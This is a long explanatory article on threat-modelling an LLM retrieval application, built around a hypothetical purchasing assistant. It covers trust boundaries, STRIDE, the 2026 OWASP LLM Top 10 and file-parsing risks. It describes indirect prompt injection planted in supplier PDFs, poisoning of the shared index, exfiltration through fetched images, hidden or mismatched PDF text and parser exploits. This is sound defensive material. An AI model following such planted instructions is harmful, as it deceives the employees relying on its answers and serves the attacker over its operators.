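# The threat map of an LLM application, from uploaded file to model response

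## What happens to an uploaded file, and what a threat map shows

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application takes a user's question, adds material that may help answer it, sends everything to the model and displays the result. Many applications also accept files, which can contain text that neither the developers nor the user wrote. That text passes through several pieces of software before some of it appears in an answer.

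Security engineers look for weak points in a route like this by threat modelling. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes this as a methodical review of a design to find and correct its security problems. One product of such a review is a threat map, a drawing of the system's users, programs and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them and marks where an attack could occur.

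### The route of one quotation

A hypothetical manufacturer buys pumps and valves from several dozen suppliers, who upload their quotations as PDF files through a web portal. Purchasing employees type questions into a web page, and an LLM-based assistant answers from the quotations. Employees can also add their own notes about suppliers to the same collection. Systems of this kind are in use. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied one that takes in customers' emails with PDF attachments and writes market reports. LLMs assist in three of its ten processes.

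A pump supplier logs in to the portal and uploads a six-page quotation. The portal records the account, the file name and the time, and saves the original in a file store. So far no component has interpreted the contents.

Next, software called a parser turns the uploaded file into the text or images the application will use. A PDF mostly holds instructions for placing characters on a page and may not contain running text, so the parser has to work out the reading order, flatten any tables into lines and, if a page is a scan, recognise the letters in the picture. Its output can differ from what a person sees when opening the same file.

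The application then cuts the text into chunks, passages often a few hundred words long that it stores and retrieves as single units. One chunk of the quotation might hold the price table and another the delivery terms. A separate, smaller model then computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. "Delivery within four weeks" and "lead time 28 days" share no words, but their embeddings should be near each other. The application stores the chunks and their embeddings in the index, which retrieval searches, along with metadata such as the supplier's name, the page number, the upload date and sometimes a list of who may read the document.

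Weeks after the upload, an employee may ask which supplier can deliver forty pumps before June. The application computes an embedding of the question and compares it with the chunk embeddings in the index. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embedding vectors. For a question q and a chunk c, this is q·c / (‖q‖‖c‖), which approaches 1 as the vectors come closer to pointing in the same direction. The application then takes the k chunks with the highest scores, which is called top-k retrieval. If k is five, the sixth-ranked chunk is left out even if it would have been useful.

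The application now assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one response. It contains the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions, such as to answer only from the quotations), the conversation so far, the retrieved chunks and the new question. If the model can call other software, the context also includes the results of those calls. The model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the entire context influences each choice. The application then formats the response and sends it to the employee's browser. In this example the browser is the sink, the component that receives the model's output and displays or executes it. Besides displaying text, a browser turns markup into links and fetches images.

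Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant stored text and giving it to the model along with the question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into much the same steps: outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and the final response. (Reranking is a second sorting of the fetched chunks, which the purchasing assistant doesn't do.) RAG is useful to a purchasing department because a new quotation becomes usable without retraining the model, and an employee can trace an answer to the document behind it. The drawback, according to Xu and colleagues, is that an attacker can work through the stored text without touching the model or the visible prompt.

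An employee can also give the assistant a file directly by attaching it to a conversation. In the simplest design, the application parses the attachment and puts its text into the context of that conversation only, without writing it to the index. (Some applications build a small temporary index when an attachment is too long to fit.) The attachment therefore does not affect the answer a colleague gets when asking about pumps the next morning. But if a quotation is in the shared index, retrieval can select its chunks for any employee's question until somebody removes them. This is why Xu and colleagues stress persistence across queries and sessions when they describe knowledge poisoning, the planting of false or malicious text in the material that retrieval searches. The chunks are copies, so deleting the PDF from the file store does not by itself delete them from the index.

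### Drawing the system and its boundaries

A data-flow diagram represents such a system with a few symbols. In the notation that Hernan and colleagues use, a rectangle stands for a person or outside system that supplies or consumes data, a circle for a process, two parallel lines for a data store and an arrow for data in motion. For security work they add a dotted line, the trust boundary, to mark where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the data may need to be validated or kept out altogether.

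The purchasing assistant's diagram has three rectangles. The suppliers are on the left, above a data vendor whose list of market prices the application imports every night. The employees, with their browsers, are on the right. Seven circles lie between: the upload portal, which also runs the nightly import; the parser; the indexer, which cuts the text into chunks and obtains their embeddings; the retriever; the context assembler; the model; and a web server that receives questions and returns answers. Three stores hold the original files, the index and past conversations.

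The conversation log is easy to forget because no step in the quotation's route depends on it. Hernan and colleagues say that every store on the diagram should have a writer and a reader, a rule that catches such omissions. Here the web server writes the log and developers read it when they investigate faults, so at least one more group can see anything confidential in an answer.

The arrows form two paths, crossed by six trust boundaries. One path runs from a supplier to the index. The other carries an employee's question to the model, adding chunks from the index on the way, and returns the answer to the browser.

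| Boundary | Where it runs | What crosses it | Why the line is there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Upload | Between outside parties and the company's servers | Quotations, the nightly price list | Company software begins to process files that outsiders composed |
| 2. Index | Between the indexer and the shared index | Chunks, embeddings, metadata | One party's text becomes material for everyone's answers |
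| 3. Request | From an employee's browser into the application | Questions, attachments, notes for the index | The application can search more than a given employee may be entitled to read |
| 4. Context | Between the retriever (or the parser, for an attachment) and the context assembler | Retrieved chunks, attachment text | Text of any origin joins the developers' instructions |
| 5. Output | Between the model and the browser | The response | The browser displays and may act on text that the context has shaped |
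| 6. Tools | Between the model and any software it can call | Requests and results | Absent from the basic assistant; needed once it can, say, send email |

The supplier's quotation crosses boundaries 1, 2, 4 and 5, while an attachment crosses 3, 4 and 5. The boundaries a text crosses show how it arrived, but not always who wrote it. For example, if a supplier emails a PDF to a buyer and the buyer attaches it to a conversation, an outsider's words enter at boundary 3 under an employee's name.

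Boundaries 2 and 4 are unusual because both sides of each run on the company's own servers. An engineer who drew boundaries only where the network's owner changes would omit both. Omitting them matters because threat analyses commonly assume that flows within a boundary are secure. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) makes this assumption in its study of a healthcare application with eight trust boundaries, and treats every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path. If the purchasing diagram had only boundary 1, the movement of a supplier's text from the index into the context would count as internal traffic, and nobody would examine it.

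Hernan and colleagues were more cautious about internal flows. They wrote that a strict theorist would ignore these flows, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail, and they advised spending most effort on the exposed flows without ignoring the rest. That advice fits LLM applications better, partly because the boundaries between trust zones are harder to place. Microsoft (2026) even says that AI dissolves the separate trust zones on which its older development method relied. The purchasing diagram suggests a less drastic change, at least for a system this simple. The zones are still there, but one boundary now has to run through the middle of the application, just before the context. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* takes a similar view and calls the assembly of the prompt "a first-class security boundary".

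### Who could attack, and from where

What an attacker can do depends mostly on which parts of the diagram they can write to and which they can read.

An outside supplier can write anything it likes into its own quotation, including the file name and text that nobody would notice on the page. It can read very little of what happens next, because the portal only confirms receipt and the assistant's answers go to the company's employees. A hostile supplier therefore sees almost nothing of its attack's effects unless it also finds a means of exfiltration, which is moving data out to a place where the supplier can read it.

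A malicious employee is better placed because they can add a misleading note about a supplier to the shared index, ask the assistant a question to see whether the note comes up, and then revise the note. They can also read whatever the retriever will fetch for their account. Hernan and colleagues pointed out that the attackers of an ordinary sales database may be insiders who need their access to do their jobs, and the same applies here.

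When a source is compromised, the party that delivers the text may be honest. If someone breaks into the data vendor's systems and alters the price list, the purchasing application fetches the altered version that night without anyone at the company deciding to accept it. The intruder can repeat this daily but, like the supplier, doesn't see the application's answers.

The user is the employee who asks the question. Users submit questions and attachments and read the responses, so one who wants more information than their job allows can keep asking until something confidential appears. Xu and colleagues include such probing queries in their threat model. The employee may also be the victim of content that someone else planted, or may upload it without knowing, as with the emailed PDF.

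### The older checklist, and where it strains

Once the diagram shows boundaries and attackers, the analyst needs a list of things that can go wrong. Many engineers use STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg wrote for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products* (1999). The letters stand for spoofing (passing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, the analyst checks each data flow and store for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, each process for all six threats, and each outside party for spoofing and repudiation. For the index, this means asking whether someone could alter the chunks, read a quotation they have no right to see, or fill the store until it stops working. For a supplier, it means asking whether a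 competitor could upload a quotation in its name, and whether the supplier could later deny having offered a price. These questions remain useful when the application includes an LLM.

Suppose the supplier includes a sentence in its quotation telling the model to present this offer as the best. OWASP (2023), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, describes the same trick with a résumé. An applicant uploads the résumé, a member of staff asks an LLM whether the person is a good candidate, and the LLM says yes whatever the résumé contains. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places an instruction in content the model will read. The supplier used its own account, so there is no spoofing. Tampering fits badly, because its standard case for Kohnfelder and Garg is an unauthorised change to data, and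 here the supplier had permission to upload the file and nobody changed it afterwards. Elevation of privilege comes closest, because they include under it the running of untrusted data as native code inside a trusted process. But no foreign code has run here. The model continued its context, as it does for every question, and that context included the supplier's instruction.

The checklist assumes that software keeps untrusted input separate from instructions. Conventional software treats such input as data, but an AI system takes in conversation and instruction as one stream, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains. Shostack, who also co-wrote the 2006 article, compares this in *PHANTOM-B* (2026) with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In both cases, the software fails to separate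 input from code, and he considers the problem currently unsolvable for LLMs.

Analysts have dealt with gaps in the STRIDE checklist in different ways. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the source code of programs that run LLM agents, divides tampering into two categories. The first covers untrusted text that passes through the prompt builder and that the model then treats as a trusted instruction. The second covers data on its way to the components that execute tools. Shostack keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds a list of eight threats, starting with prompt injection, for the parts that involve an LLM. He sees no need to change the diagrams. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider STRIDE insufficient for these systems. They applied three newer methods to the email-processing system, whose diagram has 7 stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside entities. The methods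 identified different threats and gave limited support for risks from the software supply chain and human behaviour. One system is not enough to rank the methods, but the results show that two competent teams could identify different threats from the same careful diagram.

### The two diagrams of 2023

This way of drawing an LLM application developed in 2023. In June, the security consultant GTKlondike published a data-flow diagram in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a post on the site of the AI Village, a community of people who work on AI security. OWASP had just started a project to list the main risks of LLM applications, and its participants were arguing over which behaviours were vulnerabilities and which were simply how LLMs work. GTKlondike wrote the post to try to resolve that disagreement.

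The diagram has four elements: external sources of prompts (users, but also websites and emails), the model, server-side functions, and private data. Three trust boundaries separate the model from the other elements. The boundary with external sources runs both ways, on the reasoning that outsiders can influence the model's input and, through it, the output that reaches a user's screen. The purchasing diagram numbers these two directions separately, as 3 and 5. GTKlondike then applied STRIDE to each boundary, listed strengths and weaknesses of the elements on either side, and identified seven vulnerabilities. The advice to put access controls for private data at the data source still holds, because an LLM has no concept of authorisation.

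The post set denial of service aside, and it left out the poisoning of training data because its author knew of too few real cases. For the boundary between the model and private data (boundary 2 on the purchasing diagram), it lists the disclosure of sensitive information and the control of output through prompts, but not hostile text already in the store. Researchers have since studied attacks there more than anywhere else on the map. Xu and colleagues classified work published up to April 2026, and 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that work mainly by planting content before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect the same point. These counts reflect what researchers find interesting and are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a real company this way. Still, the imbalance is hard to see without a map that puts attacks and defences at the same places.

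Version 1.1 of OWASP's list, from October 2023, includes a diagram titled "LLM Application Data Flow", which highlights where the ten risks on the list meet the flow of data in a hypothetical application. OWASP cites the AI Village post for two of those risks, prompt injection and insecure output handling, but it is unclear whether the diagram also drew on the post. GTKlondike started with the boundaries and derived threats from them, whereas OWASP collected and voted on its risks first, then placed the finished list on a diagram. A ready-made list gives different teams the same names for the same problems, but some of its risks may fit a data flow awkwardly. For example, the 2023 list includes theft of the model itself, which has no natural place on the path of a supplier's quotation.

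Both approaches are still used. The healthcare study, for instance, drew its boundaries first and then took its attacks largely from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with additions from OWASP's list. OWASP (2026) replaced that list with a new edition in August 2026. Prompt injection is still first, as LLM01, but much of the rest has moved.

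## The OWASP Top 10 as labels on the path

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications numbers its categories LLM01 to LLM10 in order of importance, and a team can use these numbers as labels on a threat map. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the OWASP group that publishes the list, counted more than 10,000 downloads of the August 2026 edition in its first 48 hours.

The order below follows Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a maker of security-testing software that quotes the OWASP document directly. SC Media and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* give the same order. Some accounts of the new edition get the order wrong. Cyber Security News, for example, lists Misinformation eighth, Hidden Context Exposure ninth and Unbounded Consumption tenth. Anyone who copies the numbers into a company policy should still check them against OWASP's document.

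The definitions in the table come mainly from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, SecureFlag (hidden context) and Bugcrowd (supply chain, poisoning and output handling). The last column applies the definitions to the purchasing assistant.

| 2026 category | What it covers | Where it applies on the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend | The context, where a supplier's text joins the developers' instructions (boundary 4) |
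| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application exposes confidential data to someone with no right to it | The retriever, the response and the conversation log |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs, so a bad output can do damage | Tool calls (boundary 6), which the basic assistant lacks |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | An attacker has tampered with a model, dataset or software component that comes from outside | The parser, both models and the nightly price list |
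| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone manipulates data or the model itself to change what the model does | Training, before the path begins; on a wider reading, also the index (boundary 2) |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model | Uploads, employees' requests and the model |
| LLM07 Misinformation | A false or unsupported answer is credible enough to influence a decision | The response, once an employee relies on it |
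| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | An attacker obtains instructions or data that the application gives the model but hides from users | The context, by way of the response |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The application creates, stores or searches embeddings in an unsafe way | The indexer, the index and the retriever |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | The browser (boundary 5) |

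"Supply Chain" can confuse people in a purchasing department, because the suppliers in LLM04 are the companies and projects that provide the application's software, models and datasets. An intruder who alters the data vendor's price list is attacking the supply chain in this sense, but a pump maker that puts a hostile sentence in its own quotation is not.

The OWASP Top 10 has no category for the parser. A fault in the parsing software could come under LLM04, and an instruction that the parser extracts from an invisible part of a page would come under LLM01. An engineer working only from the list might never ask whether the parser's output matches what a person sees in the file.

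The ranks are also a poor guide to priorities in a particular application. The basic purchasing assistant can't call any tools, so third-ranked Excessive Agency (LLM03) doesn't apply to it, while Improper Output Handling, ranked last, matters because every answer passes through a browser. If the company later lets the assistant send email, LLM03 will apply, and the engineers will also need OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. That list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. According to Invicti, OWASP now reserves the LLM Top 10 for models that serve as components of an application.

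### From the 2025 numbers to the 2026 numbers

Much of the material an engineer will find still uses the 2025 edition's numbers. Even the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and GenAI* page lists discussion channels with the old numbers in their names.

| 2025 number | Category | 2026 number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 |
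| LLM03 | Supply Chain | LLM04 |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | LLM10 |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | LLM03 |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage, now Hidden Context Exposure | LLM08 |
| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM09 |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | LLM07 |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 |

Only the first two numbers mean the same thing in both editions. In an old test report, LLM05 refers to unsafe handling of the model's output, while in a new one it refers to poisoning. Adding the year, as in LLM05:2026, avoids the confusion.

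The 2026 list renames System Prompt Leakage because the category now covers everything the application gives the model without showing it to the user. SecureFlag, which teaches secure programming, includes retrieved text and the descriptions of tools the model can call. rharang had criticized the old name in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. He thought the real danger was that people would believe system prompts to be secure. In his view, they are "basically public" and nobody should put a secret in one.

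Suppose the purchasing assistant's system prompt mentions the price above which an order needs a second signature. An employee who gets the model to repeat its instructions learns where to set the price of a dishonest order, even though the leaked text contains no password or personal data. OWASP treats exposure largely as something that makes other attacks easier, and Invicti reports that its severity scale runs from informational to critical. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover the hidden context and to keep secrets out of it. This is hard to do completely in a RAG application, because the retrieved chunks are part of the hidden context and may contain confidential prices. If an employee sees a price that they have no right to see, LLM02 applies as well.

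Improper Output Handling fell from fifth on the 2025 list to tenth, the largest drop of any category, while OWASP broadened what it covers. It now includes terminals and programming tools that act on control codes in the model's output, and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources the output refers to. An attacker can exfiltrate data through these fetches. DeepStrike, a security testing company, adds that the category now covers insecure code written by AI assistants. Invicti attributes the drop to other risks becoming more urgent. The ranking is relative, so the risk itself may have stayed the same or grown, and the drop is no reason to remove existing protections.

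### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026 OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its project leaders told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that they built classifiers to sort the records, and that 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Invicti defends the incident data's small weight, arguing that one year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of people who attack and defend these systems daily.

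Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, supported by both the vote and the incidents. Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. OWASP attributes this difference to what it calls a defence effect. In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it argues that companies put so much work into stopping injection that few successful attacks end up in public records, which makes the danger look smaller than it is.

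This may be right, but a low count can't establish it. Few recorded incidents could also mean that attackers seldom try injection, or that the databases miss it. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, so a hostile sentence in one company's quotation may never become an entry. The count also depends on how incidents are categorized. If a planted instruction made an assistant reveal a competitor's prices, and each record could have only one category, a classifier could reasonably file the case under Sensitive Information Disclosure. That category also raises a difficulty for OWASP's explanation, because the vote and the incident data agreed there even though companies work hard to prevent data leaks too.

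Several checks would help to decide between these explanations:

- Companies could count the injection attempts they block. If defence explains the low count, blocked attempts should be common.
- Researchers could compare similar applications with stronger and weaker defences. The weakly defended ones should suffer more successful injections for the same number of attempts.
- Instructions hidden in images, audio or video offer another comparison, because Invicti describes this route as mostly undefended. Attempts by that route should succeed more often than attempts through text.
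- Someone could reread a sample of the 6,639 records and count how many of those filed elsewhere began with an injection. A large share would mean that the sorting had lowered the count.

A weighted average of ranks might not have put prompt injection first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. If Sensitive Information Disclosure came second in both, it would score 2 and take first place. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote shares in which prompt injection had a very large lead, or adjusted the result by judgement. Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason prompt injection stayed first, which suggests that judgement played a part. The incident data therefore supports first place less strongly than OWASP's mention of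 "thousands of real-world incidents" might suggest.

Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, in the opposite direction. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Under the same weights, a hypothetical category ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incidents would average 7.25, so even a very large disagreement moves a category only a little.

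Here, OWASP attributes the gap to practitioners underestimating how often a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The purchasing assistant could do similar harm by giving a delivery time of 4 weeks when the quotation lists 14. Neither error requires an attacker. A database of AI harms probably contains many such errors, so the gap may partly arise because practitioners were thinking about attacks while the database recorded anything that went wrong. The finding still matters for a threat map because a supplier who wants to deceive an employee can exploit the same trust in fluent answers.

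### One quotation under several categories

The categories overlap, so assigning one to each step isn't enough. Suppose a pump supplier adds to its quotation a passage likely to match most questions about pumps. In the passage, the supplier tells the model to recommend the company and claims a delivery time that it can't meet.

The effects of one file can fall under four OWASP labels. When the indexer stores the passage, it puts poisoned material in the company's index, which suggests LLM05. When retrieval gives the passage a high score for a question it doesn't answer, that weakness falls under LLM09. LLM01 applies once the passage reaches the context and the model follows the instruction. If an employee then believes the promised delivery time, LLM07 applies too.

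LLM05 is the most debatable of the four. Bugcrowd, a company that organises security testing, defines poisoning as the manipulation of training or fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). The quotation isn't used for training, so it would fall outside that definition. But OWASP's other AI guidance, the AI Exchange, also uses "data poisoning" for documents planted in the material a RAG system searches. A team that uses the narrower definition should probably write LLM09 at the index instead and note the choice on the map.

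The ten categories overlap because they describe different kinds of things. Prompt injection is an attack method, embeddings are part of the system, and disclosure and misinformation are results. One category can also appear in several places. With LLM02, for example, the retriever might fetch a quotation that the employee isn't allowed to read, the response might repeat its prices, and a developer might later find those prices in the conversation log. A map is clearer if each label includes a place, such as "LLM02 at the log", because a fix in one place may leave the others open.

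### How the AI Exchange divides the same threats

The OWASP AI Exchange, which Rob van der Veer founded in 2022, is a separate OWASP project that covers every kind of AI. Its *AI Security Overview* groups threats by when and how an attacker reaches the system. Development-time threats affect the model while its data is being prepared or while it is being trained or acquired. Input threats work through the inputs and outputs of the model's normal use. The remaining threats affect the running system by other routes, such as a database break-in.

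This puts indirect prompt injection in a different group from attacks on the stored retrieval data. The OWASP AI Exchange uses the term "augmentation data" for anything the application adds to the model's input, including retrieved chunks and system prompts. It treats manipulation and leakage of this data as separate threats. It also gives each of five RAG stages, from ingestion to generation, its own trust boundary. These correspond fairly closely to boundaries 1 to 5 on the purchasing map.

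The distinctions are useful when several people could tamper with the index. A supplier's planted instruction is indirect prompt injection. A false delivery time without any instruction is poisoning of the searched material. An employee who forges a note's date to make it look current manipulates augmentation data without changing the note's text. An intruder who can write directly to the index can change what retrieval finds without touching any source document. In the Top 10, LLM05 or LLM09 could cover all four cases, but the company would have to look for them in different places, because a review of uploaded files would not reveal an intruder who wrote directly to the index.

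Leaks divide in a similar way. An answer may disclose a chunk that the employee has no right to read, or someone may copy chunks directly from the index or the logs. The OWASP AI Exchange also lists input leakage, for instance when an application sends employees' questions to a model that another company runs. LLM02 is the closest Top 10 category for all of these.

Some threats in the OWASP AI Exchange don't clearly match any entry in the Top 10. One concerns what an application does when a component fails. Suppose the purchasing assistant checks an employee's permissions before retrieval, but skips the check whenever the permissions server is slow. An attacker who can slow that server down can bypass the check. The AI Exchange describes the Top 10 as intentionally incomplete, a way to learn the main concerns quickly.

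The OWASP AI Exchange provides questions for choosing which threats to treat, including whether anyone besides trusted engineers can influence the documents, whether retrieval respects each document's access rules, and whether retrieved content can reach a browser. For the purchasing assistant, the answers to the first and last are yes. The answers can also rule threats out. If a company's only worry about indirect injection is that data will leak, and the system has no way to send data to an attacker, the company need not treat that risk. This exemption needs care because a browser that loads an image from an outside address may send data to an attacker even when the model has no tools.

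The AI Exchange's categories also overlap. It classes indirect prompt injection as a threat through use of the model, although the supplier who plants the instruction may never use the assistant. Its RAG guidance applies "data poisoning" to documents in a live system, while its main table of threats uses the term for training and fine-tuning data. A team can use both the Exchange and the Top 10 on the same map, since the Exchange's questions are better for finding threats and the Top 10 numbers are more convenient for reporting them.

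### Designing for a model that will be fooled

The 2026 edition's advice for the whole path is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." As Invicti quotes it, OWASP wants developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. For prompt injection, Infosecurity Magazine reports more specific advice, which is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

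This advice is slightly at odds with the defence effect. If developers can't build a model that reliably resists injection, it is unclear what has kept the incident count so low. The two claims can both be true if most of the successful defence happens in the software around the model. Evidence about which defences stopped which attacks would settle this, but an incident count doesn't provide it.

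To apply the advice to the purchasing map, an engineer can imagine that the hostile supplier wrote the model's entire response. The browser would then receive any links and image addresses the supplier chose, but ordinary software can refuse to load them regardless of the model's output. If the assistant could send email, a rule outside the model could restrict the recipients. These limits don't depend on anyone detecting the hostile sentence in the quotation.

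They do much less against a false answer. Suppose the response is plain text that recommends the supplier's pumps and gives an invented delivery time. The browser displays it correctly, and the model stays within its permissions. Whether it causes serious harm depends on whether the employee checks the original quotation or another source before placing the order.

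## What the software reads in an uploaded file

A supplier's quotation crosses boundary 1 when the upload portal accepts the file. The company's software then extracts the text, and every later answer about the quotation depends on that text. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) catalogues 38 attacks from 43 publications, and 12 of those attacks fall under document ingestion.

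A hostile file can exploit a vulnerability in the parser, for instance to make it open a private file on the server. It can also contain text that differs from what a reader sees on the page, which a parser working as intended will extract. A software update can stop the exploit, but the updated parser will still extract the hidden text.

### The intake steps

| Step | What it can detect | What gets through |
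| --- | --- | --- |
| Type and size checks | Programs renamed as PDFs, files over the upload limit | Any valid PDF of moderate size |
| Malware scan | Known malicious programs, suspicious macros and scripts | New exploits, and hostile or false sentences |
| Decompression | Archives that expand past a limit, file names that point outside the working folder | Hidden text in a file of normal size |
| Parsing | Files too damaged to read | Valid files whose text differs from the page |
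| Character recognition | Text in scans and photographs | Misread digits, and any instruction printed in the image |
| Clean-up of the text | Invisible characters, some look-alike letters | Anything hostile in ordinary characters |

A type check has to look at the file's opening bytes, because the sender chooses the extension in the name. Li (2026) explains in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* that Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives of linked files in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with tags. These archives begin like any other ZIP archive, so the application must also look inside to identify the file type.

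The malware scan runs too early to help with hidden text, and it looks for malicious code, which a quotation with a false delivery time in white letters does not contain. Li argues that malware scanners and prompt-injection detectors will both miss the Office files in that study, which contain neither code nor instructions to the model.

### Faults in the parser

Parsers are large programs, partly because file formats are complicated. The Office standard alone runs to more than 5,000 pages, according to Li. Some parsers are written in languages that leave memory management to the developer. If a file gives a false length for one of its parts, such a parser may write past the memory it has reserved, and then crash or, at worst, run the attacker's code. Path traversal exploits file names. An archive can contain an entry whose name leads out of the intended folder, and software that doesn't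 check the name will write the entry to that location, perhaps over a configuration file.

An XML document can define a placeholder, called an external entity, whose content comes from another file or a network address. If the parser fills in the placeholder, it opens that file or address with the server's permissions.

*CVE-2025-66516 Detail*, a December 2025 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a serious fault of this kind in Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many file types. A PDF can include a form written in an XML format called XFA, and a crafted form could make Tika resolve external entities. The fault affected the central component, tika-core, from version 1.13 to 3.2.1, as well as the modules that handle PDFs. According to SecurityWeek, the usual results of such faults are leaked information, requests from the server to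 other machines, denial of service and, in some cases, execution of an attacker's code.

A hostile supplier can't read the purchasing assistant's answers but might be able to exploit this fault anyway. If the parser can reach the internet, an external reference can make it contact a server the supplier controls. If the parser puts a private file's contents into the extracted text, those contents could enter the index, where an employee might find them.

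ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025) reports the maximum severity score, 10.0. Severity measures the possible damage, not how likely an attack is. A statistical forecast in the record from CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, put the likelihood of exploitation at about 7% on 29 November 2026, higher than for roughly 95% of scored vulnerabilities.

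The repair was easy to get wrong because an earlier record of the fault, CVE-2025-54988, named the PDF module. The attack enters there, but the fault and its fix were in tika-core. According to NVD, anyone who updated the module but left tika-core below version 3.2.2 remained vulnerable. A threat map that includes "LLM04 at the parser" therefore also needs a list of the parser's components and their versions.

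Sandboxed parsing limits the damage from undiscovered faults. The parser runs in an isolated process with no network connection, no passwords, no access to other uploads, and fixed limits on memory and time. An external reference can then reach little of value. The application loses little legitimate content, only linked pictures or text stored outside the document and documents that exceed the memory or time limits.

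Nouyep and colleagues place the trust boundary where documents arrive and treat preprocessing as an internal stage with no direct attack surface, though an attacker can reach it through the documents. The Tika fault is a reason to draw another boundary around the parser, which is often the first program to interpret an outsider's bytes in detail. The rest of the application should trust the parser's output no more than the upload itself.

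### Files that exhaust the machine

A small upload can take a lot of work to process, so limiting upload size isn't enough. The usual ZIP compression can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB upload may expand to roughly 10 GB, and archives nested inside archives can expand much further. A single-colour image 50,000 pixels wide and 50,000 high can also compress to a small file, but it needs about 7.5 GB of memory at three bytes per pixel. The software should count the bytes as it decompresses a file and stop at a limit, since the size that an archive declares may be false.

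Attackers can also target processing time. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) turned academic papers into page images and ran character recognition on them, which took over 20 seconds per paper on average. At that rate, a thousand uploads would occupy one machine for about five and a half hours. A page limit would not block every slow file. Three of Liu and Ming's one-page test PDFs, which had incomplete font information, timed out in LM Studio, a desktop application for running models locally.

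These attacks fall under LLM06 (Unbounded Consumption). The purchasing company could limit each file's expanded size, page count, pixel count, and processing time, as well as the number of files per account. It could also parse uploads on separate machines so that a flood of quotations doesn't delay employees' questions.

These limits will sometimes exclude a legitimate file, such as a supplier's 900-page parts catalogue. The application should then reject the file and tell the supplier why. If it indexes only the first 200 pages instead, the assistant may answer from the prices without the conditions at the end.

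### Two versions of the same document

A PDF draws a letter by giving a character code, which the font turns into a shape. Text extraction uses a separate table to turn the same code into a character in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's letters and symbols. The table exists so that people can search and copy text, and the PDF standard doesn't require it to agree with the shapes. Liu and Ming looked for places where the two can diverge and confirmed 25, in four families:

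- In the replacement family, the table, or a substitute text intended for accessibility, gives other words than the page. In one illustration the page shows "SAFE" and the extracted text is "FRAUD".
- Hidden text is in the file but not visible on the page. It may be transparent, almost infinitely small, outside the page's edges, behind a picture, or in a layer that is switched off.
- A PDF stores text in any order and places it by coordinates. A parser that follows the stored order may read a table down its columns instead of across its rows, and attach a price to the wrong pump.
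- Incomplete font information forces the parser to guess at characters, and different parsers guess differently.

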